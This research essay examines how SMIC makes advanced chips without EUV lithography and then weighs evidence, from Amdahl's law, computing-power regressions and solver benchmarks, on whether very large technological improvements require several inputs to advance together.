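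Besides using repeated patterning, SMIC's engineers made up for some of the missing resolution by changing the circuit layout to save space. They used two fins (the thin ridges of silicon that carry current) per transistor instead of the three or four in early designs of this type, and moved an electrical contact from beside the transistor to directly above it.

### What the substitution costs

Repeated patterning adds masks, coatings and etching steps, and every new pattern has to line up with the ones before it. Suppose that each critical step ruins 0.5 per cent of the chips. After 10 steps, 95 per cent of the chips work, but after 40 steps only 82 per cent do. The 0.5 per cent is invented, and real losses could be much larger. A teardown can't measure SMIC's yield, because it examines a chip that worked. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker,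 2026) lists larger chips, lower yields and longer production times among the drawbacks, and reports that experts doubt further advances would make economic sense.

The finished chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, is also slow for its time, performing about as well as the best Android phones of three years ago. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more work on one watt, which is more than five times as much work per watt. EUV isn't the only reason for this gap, because Apple also uses newer TSMC processes and has better core designs.

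SMIC's accounts suggest that it can bear the costs for now. In the third quarter of 2026, it had record revenue of $3.19 billion, a gross margin of 29.9 per cent, and factories running at 97.3 per cent of capacity, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. These figures include SMIC's many older and simpler chips, so its advanced chips could be losing money. Customers in China have few alternatives and may accept prices that would not be competitive elsewhere. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, compared with Nvidia's 678,000, according to IDC figures cited by Global Times. These figures don't account for how powerful each chip is.

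Further progress will be harder. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4, a successor to N+3, could fit 21 per cent more transistors into the same area. That would roughly match TSMC's N5, which Huawei was already using in 2020, before the controls cut off its access. To make N+4, SMIC would probably have to use quadruple patterning on another wiring layer and reduce several spacings at once. Each change is plausible, but Ahmad and Wagner expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the move to N+3. A further generation might match a less dense version of Intel's 18A, at much higher cost.

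*EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, also doubts that repeated patterning with low yields can compete in the long run. Zeiss is not neutral, because it would benefit from EUV sales, but the teardown supports the same view.

Huawei plans to stack layers of transistors instead. It calls this LogicFolding and aims for 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031. Stacking shortens the wires, which could make chips faster as well as denser. However, Huawei's figure counts the transistors in all the layers above each square millimetre. Counted the same way, an AMD chip due in 2026 has about 460 million.

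### A substitute that also came from abroad

SMIC replaced ASML's EUV machines with older ASML machines, which it could still buy, rather than with Chinese ones. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous specialist, estimates that about 350 advanced lithography machines are at risk from a proposed ban. The ban is part of the MATCH Act, which its supporters have attached to the US Senate's defence bill. The Act would end sales of all immersion machines to China, and the Senate's version would also stop ASML from servicing those already there.

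Chinese toolmakers are far from filling that gap. They planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. The Chinese machines still rely on important foreign parts, mostly from Japan, and are slower and less reliable than ASML's. Tom's Hardware compares the best of them to a model ASML designed in 2008. China also has an EUV prototype, but it had not made any chips as of August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

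Chinese companies have found software and knowledge easier to replace than machines. The US restricted design software for advanced chips in 2022, and Huawei can't buy from the leading American suppliers, yet it has designed several generations of phone chips with Chinese tools. At the government's direction, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 manufacturing processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong. Hua Hong can learn these processes from engineers and documents, but it still needs immersion lithography machines to use them.

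## Do improvements of many orders of magnitude always need several inputs?

Weather forecasters and chipmakers improved several inputs over the same decades, and at times a shortage of one limited what they could do with the others. One might conclude from these cases that any technology that improves a thousandfold or more needs several inputs to advance together. This claim could mean three different things.

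- **Joint progress:** several inputs improved over the same period.
- **Necessity:** the technology could not have improved as much without progress in each input.
- **Reinforcement:** progress in one input made progress in another more valuable.

Only necessity and reinforcement imply that holding back one input slows the rest. In an example of joint progress, a program runs 100 times faster because chips became 10 times faster and programmers made the code 10 times more efficient. If chips had never improved, the programmers' work would still have made the program 10 times faster.

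To test whether two inputs reinforce each other, we need results for all four combinations of their old and new versions. If new chips alone give a 10-fold gain and new code alone gives another 10-fold gain, both together should give a 100-fold gain if they act independently. A larger combined gain means that they reinforce each other, while a smaller one means that their effects partly overlap. By this test, the Transformer and compute reinforce each other, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows in larger training runs.

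### Why small parts limit large improvements

The strongest argument that very large improvements need several inputs comes from Amdahl's law, which applies to computer programs and to anything else whose costs or delays add up. Suppose a factory takes 100 hours to make a machine, including one hour for inspection. If inspection never gets faster, the factory can't make the machine in less than an hour, however much it improves everything else. An unimproved part that makes up 1 per cent of the total therefore limits the overall gain to 100-fold, and one that makes up 0.1 per cent limits it to 1,000-fold.

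More generally, suppose a part makes up a share s of the original total and improves g-fold, while the whole improves G-fold. The part's new cost, s/g, can't be larger than the new total, 1/G, so

g ≥ s × G

A part with a 1 per cent share doesn't have to improve at all for a 10-fold overall gain, but it has to improve at least 10,000-fold for a millionfold gain. The claim is therefore more plausible for improvements of many orders of magnitude than for small ones. The factory can avoid the limit only by removing the step, for example with a design that needs no inspection.

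The argument that improvements of many orders of magnitude need several inputs fails when the inputs' contributions multiply. A program's running time is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the computer does per second. If a new algorithm needs one millionth as many operations, the program runs a million times faster on the same computer, and the algorithm alone has produced the whole gain.

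A result that depends on multiplying several factors can keep improving only while at least one of them can still improve. Chipmakers had to improve several factors in their resolution formula because each one has a limit.

### When parts depend on each other

Connections between parts can also slow progress. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) modelled a technology as a set of components whose costs add up to its total cost. Each attempt at innovation starts with a randomly chosen component and draws new random costs for it and the components that depend on it. The new costs are kept only if their sum is lower than before.

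Suppose a single component has a cost c between 0 and 1, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost from that range, with every value equally likely. An attempt finds a lower cost with probability c, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average, so the expected saving per attempt is c × c/2. As the cost falls, successes become rarer and smaller, and after t attempts the cost is roughly proportional to 1/t.

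If each change affects d components, their new costs have to be low at the same time, which is much less likely. The cost then falls as

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γ × d))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1, cutting the cost tenfold takes 10 times as many attempts if the components are independent, but 1,000 times as many if each change affects three of them. With three, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by about 20 per cent, a common figure in real industries.

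In this model, the total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement, so a technology can have many inputs and still improve quickly if people can change each one without disturbing the others. If some components have more connections than others, the slowest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost, as Amdahl's law implies. In one simulation with seven components, a single highly connected component came to dominate the cost, and progress stalled for long periods between sudden large drops.

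The model assumes blind trial and error and a fixed pattern of connections. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a good designer should do better, and suggest that engineers could speed up progress by reducing the connections. They propose comparing the connections in real designs with how the costs of those designs changed over time, but this is difficult because nobody can directly count attempts at innovation. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. The model also can't show that most technologies have costs that add up, because it assumes this.

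### Computing power in five fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measured what more computing power achieved in five fields. It recorded the computers people used rather than how much they spent, because the same money buys far more computing every year. It then fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Measure of computing power | Gain from 10 times more | Variation explained |
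|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | Positions examined per second | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | FLOP/s | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | FLOP/s of the weather agency's computers | About 0.3°F less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real shape, out of 100 | Processors × speed × time | 6.7 points | 87% |
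| Oil exploration | Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | FLOP/s of BP's computers | 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

Computing power explains 49 to 94 per cent of the variation in performance. In every field, each tenfold increase in computing power produced the same improvement, so steady gains required exponential growth in computing power. The American weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, but the error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell only by about half, from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

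Whether gains look steady or exponential depends partly on the scale. An Elo rating measures a player's skill from results against rated opponents, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies those odds by 10^(242/400), or about four. If computing power grows exponentially, the rating therefore rises steadily while the odds grow exponentially.

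The evidence is uneven across fields. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but found usable figures for only five systems. They meant to study four oil companies but dropped three, two for lack of data and one because its data looked unreliable. The estimate for BP, the remaining company, also depends on the difference between two very large trends. Its computing power grew about 200,000-fold in 21 years, which should have raised its success rate by about 230 percentage points according to the formula. To match BP's actual results, the formula includes the assumption that drilling became 14 points harder every year.

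### What these regressions cannot show

More computing power clearly improves performance in these fields. The weather agency can test this before buying a faster computer by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours and checking whether the forecast improves. Neil Thompson says in MIT News' *Q&A* that forecasts improve sharply when the agency installs a new machine.

It is much harder to tell how much of the long-run improvement came from computing power alone, because algorithms improved over the same years. Suppose that ten times more computing power adds 100 Elo points to a chess program, that computing power grows tenfold every seven years, and that better algorithms add another 142 points in the same period. A regression on computing power would then give 242 points per tenfold increase and explain all of the variation. It would give the same result if algorithms had contributed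 100 points and computing power 142.

An explained share of 88 per cent therefore doesn't mean that algorithms contributed only 12 per cent. Thompson told MIT News that users constantly have to redesign their algorithms to take advantage of more powerful machines, so the gains attributed to computing power include the results of this work. In chess, the measure mixes computing power with algorithms, because more efficient code examines more positions per second on the same computer.

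Thompson and colleagues also tested whether larger jumps in computing power came with larger jumps in performance. Computing power explained 24 per cent of the changes in performance in Go, 18 per cent in oil exploration and 3 per cent in chess. It explained 37 per cent for three-day weather forecasts but at most 8 per cent for longer ones. The test is demanding, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. Still, these much lower figures suggest that the shared upward trend explains much of the original result.

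Experiments that hold the software fixed show the effect of computing power more clearly. Rosetta@home, a volunteer project on protein folding, ran the same methods with different amounts of computation. On the hardest kind of problem, the kind used in the main analysis, ten times more computation added only 0.3 points out of 100 according to the regression table, though the paper's text gives the gain as 3 per cent. Both figures are well below the 6.7 points found by comparing different systems. Much of the difference presumably came from better methods, such as the neural networks in Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.

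In chess, by contrast, a study cited by Thompson and colleagues found that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him a few years later, used far more computing power.

Thompson nevertheless doubts that other kinds of innovation can make up for a slowdown in chips in many fields, because the past gains from chips were so large. These regressions can't test whether continued gains from chips are necessary, because computing power kept growing in all five fields.

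### Old software on new computers

Researchers have measured the two contributions separately for software that solves planning problems, by running old and new versions on the same computer. A linear program finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several factories. A mixed-integer program is much harder to solve because some of the answers have to be whole numbers, such as how many warehouses to build.

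In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared the best commercial solvers from the start and end of that period. They measured the effect of hardware by running the same software on an old Pentium III and a modern desktop processor. The average running time fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, a gain of about 20-fold. To measure the effect of algorithms, they ran old and new solvers on the same modern computer.

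| Problem type | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20-fold | 9-fold | 180-fold |
| Mixed-integer | 20-fold | 50-fold | 1,000-fold |

Users didn't have to buy a new computer for each new solver to get the algorithmic gain, so these results are better evidence that hardware and algorithms improved together than that large improvements require both. However, the new software would not run on the old machine, so the combined figures depend on the assumption that the two gains multiply.

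*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that solvers for mixed-integer problems doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with the hardware held fixed. Better software alone therefore made them almost 700,000 times faster. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that users always need several improved inputs to benefit from a huge gain. But programmers developed and tested these solvers on ever faster computers, so the result doesn't show that they would have found the same improvements without faster hardware.

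These averages depend heavily on how researchers count problems that the old software can't solve. Koch and colleagues show that the same results can give a speed-up of 37-fold to 8,125-fold, depending on the time limit and the penalty for failing to finish. This may be one reason published estimates vary so much. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports combined gains of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s and finds that no single technique explains them.

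Some problems needed one particular input. The old solvers could not finish 149 of the 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection within a day, even on the modern computer, while the new ones took 104 seconds on average. Faster machines would have helped with few of these, because hardly any problems took the old solvers between two hours and a day. Very large linear programs, by contrast, needed better hardware. One problem published in 2008 needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, more than most researchers could get at the time, and the first solution took 139 days.

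Better algorithms can also make new hardware less useful. A mixed-integer solver repeatedly splits a problem into smaller cases, and a computer with more processor cores can work on more of them at once. But the best new algorithms reduce the number of cases, sometimes to one, leaving the extra cores mostly idle. Koch and colleagues conclude that progress in hardware and algorithms is now partly "non-synergistic".

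### Do faster computers help people find better algorithms?

Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* discusses why hardware and algorithms often improve at similar rates. One possible explanation is that programmers always have plenty of ideas but need faster computers to try them. If so, the slower improvement of single processor cores should also slow the improvement of algorithms that run one step at a time, while algorithms that use many cores should keep improving as before.

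The solvers provide some evidence against a close link between hardware and algorithmic progress. Koch and colleagues found that hardware had mostly stopped making solvers faster, but that every new release still brought significant algorithmic gains. They also found that each new idea now helps a smaller share of problems, so progress may slow anyway. Slow growth in the speed of each core may not have limited the research much, because developers can test many problems at once on separate cores.

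### All four combinations

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) also ran new software on an old computer. They used SAT problems, where the task is to determine whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a long list of logical conditions. They gave three old and three new solvers 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average share solved.

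| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, but neither came close to new solvers on the new computer. The new computer raised the share solved by about 14 percentage points for old solvers and 49 for new ones. The combination solved more than the roughly 71 per cent expected if the two gains multiplied, so hardware and algorithms seem to reinforce each other here.

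However, if many problems need both improvements to finish within the 15-minute limit, the number solved can jump even when the gains in speed only multiply. The result also depends on the choice of problems. The researchers wanted a set that was challenging but not entirely out of reach for old solvers or old computers, and a harder or easier set could have given a different pattern.

The results for individual solvers show more clearly that the best algorithm can depend on the computer. Grasp, the oldest solver, solved 73 problems on the old machine and only 76 on the new one, while Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. Among the new solvers, MapleSAT solved the fewest problems on the old machine and the most on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect its developers tuned it closely to modern hardware. Someone who could test only on the old machine would have misjudged how these solvers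 rank on the new one. AI developers can similarly misjudge which methods work in large training runs if they rely on small ones.

### Algorithms that improved alone, or not at all

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers a much wider range of problems. It uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families. A family is all the algorithms for one task, such as sorting a list. The study includes only methods that guarantee the right answer, and measures progress by how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

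About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, so almost all of their users' gains came from better hardware. At the other extreme, 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, usually because someone replaced a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For a problem with 100 items, a method that needs 2^100 steps would take about 40 trillion years on a computer that does a billion steps a second. A method that needs 100³ steps would finish in a thousandth of a second, a speedup that no plausible improvement in hardware could have matched.

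The Computing Community Consortium (2024) gives another example, finding which run of adjacent numbers in a list has the largest sum. Over 30 years, better algorithms cut the number of steps for a list of n numbers from n³ to n, which is a trillionfold gain for a list of a million numbers. Hardware improved about 30,000-fold over the same period.

How algorithms compare with hardware depends on the size of the problem.

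| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

Suppose a new algorithm cuts the number of steps from n² to n × log₂ n. The gain is about 100-fold for 1,000 items but more than 30 million-fold for a billion. This is a form of reinforcement, because people can use the larger gain only if they have the data and memory to attempt the larger problem.

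These figures count steps in the worst case, so they may not match the speed-up in practice. Sherry and Thompson checked whether better algorithms tend to need extra work that this measure ignores, and found almost no sign of it in the algorithm families for which they had data. There are exceptions, such as some fast methods for multiplying matrices, which need so much extra work that no one uses them.

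Algorithms can also reach a limit. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families known by then, but the share fell in later decades. Some algorithms may already use the mathematical minimum number of steps, in which case only faster hardware or an approximate answer can save time.

### The problem with choosing examples

Weather forecasting and chips are poor evidence that the claim holds everywhere, because people choose them as examples partly for how well they fit. Someone who started with textbook algorithms could just as easily conclude that one input is usually enough. Sherry and Thompson describe a mistake of this kind from 2010, when the US President's science advisers wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from faster processors "in many areas" but gave evidence only from linear solvers.

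We can also find several inputs improving together in almost any technology, because the number of inputs depends on how finely we divide them. We could count a solver's software as one input, or as dozens of techniques that all improved together. Counting the techniques separately makes the claim look true, but we learn nothing new about what would happen if hardware stopped improving.

A fairer test would start with a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they improved. Researchers would then estimate how much of each technology's gain remains when one input is returned to its original level. Sherry and Thompson come closest to such a list, though theirs covers only algorithms that textbook authors thought important. The closest work to the estimate is by Fichte and colleagues, who studied a single kind of problem.

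### Where the claim is likely to hold

The evidence shows that improvements of many orders of magnitude don't always need several inputs, at least in the use of a technology. They are most likely to need several where costs, delays or errors add up and nobody can remove the slowest part. Weather forecasting is a fairly good example, because errors in the starting data remain however accurately a computer solves the equations. Several inputs are also more likely to be necessary when every input is close to a limit, as in chipmaking, or when engineers can't change one part without redesigning several others.

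Inputs are most likely to reinforce one another when a better method saves more on larger problems, or when programmers design the method for hardware that earlier users didn't have. One input is more likely to be enough when the inputs' contributions multiply and that input can still improve a lot. This is most common in tasks with an exact mathematical definition, because a new algorithm can replace the whole calculation at once.

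AI development has features of both kinds. A more efficient training method multiplies the value of the available compute, so a large enough improvement could in principle make up for having fewer chips. But a research project's total time is the sum of the time its steps take, so training runs that nobody can shorten would limit how much the project could gain from speeding up the other steps.
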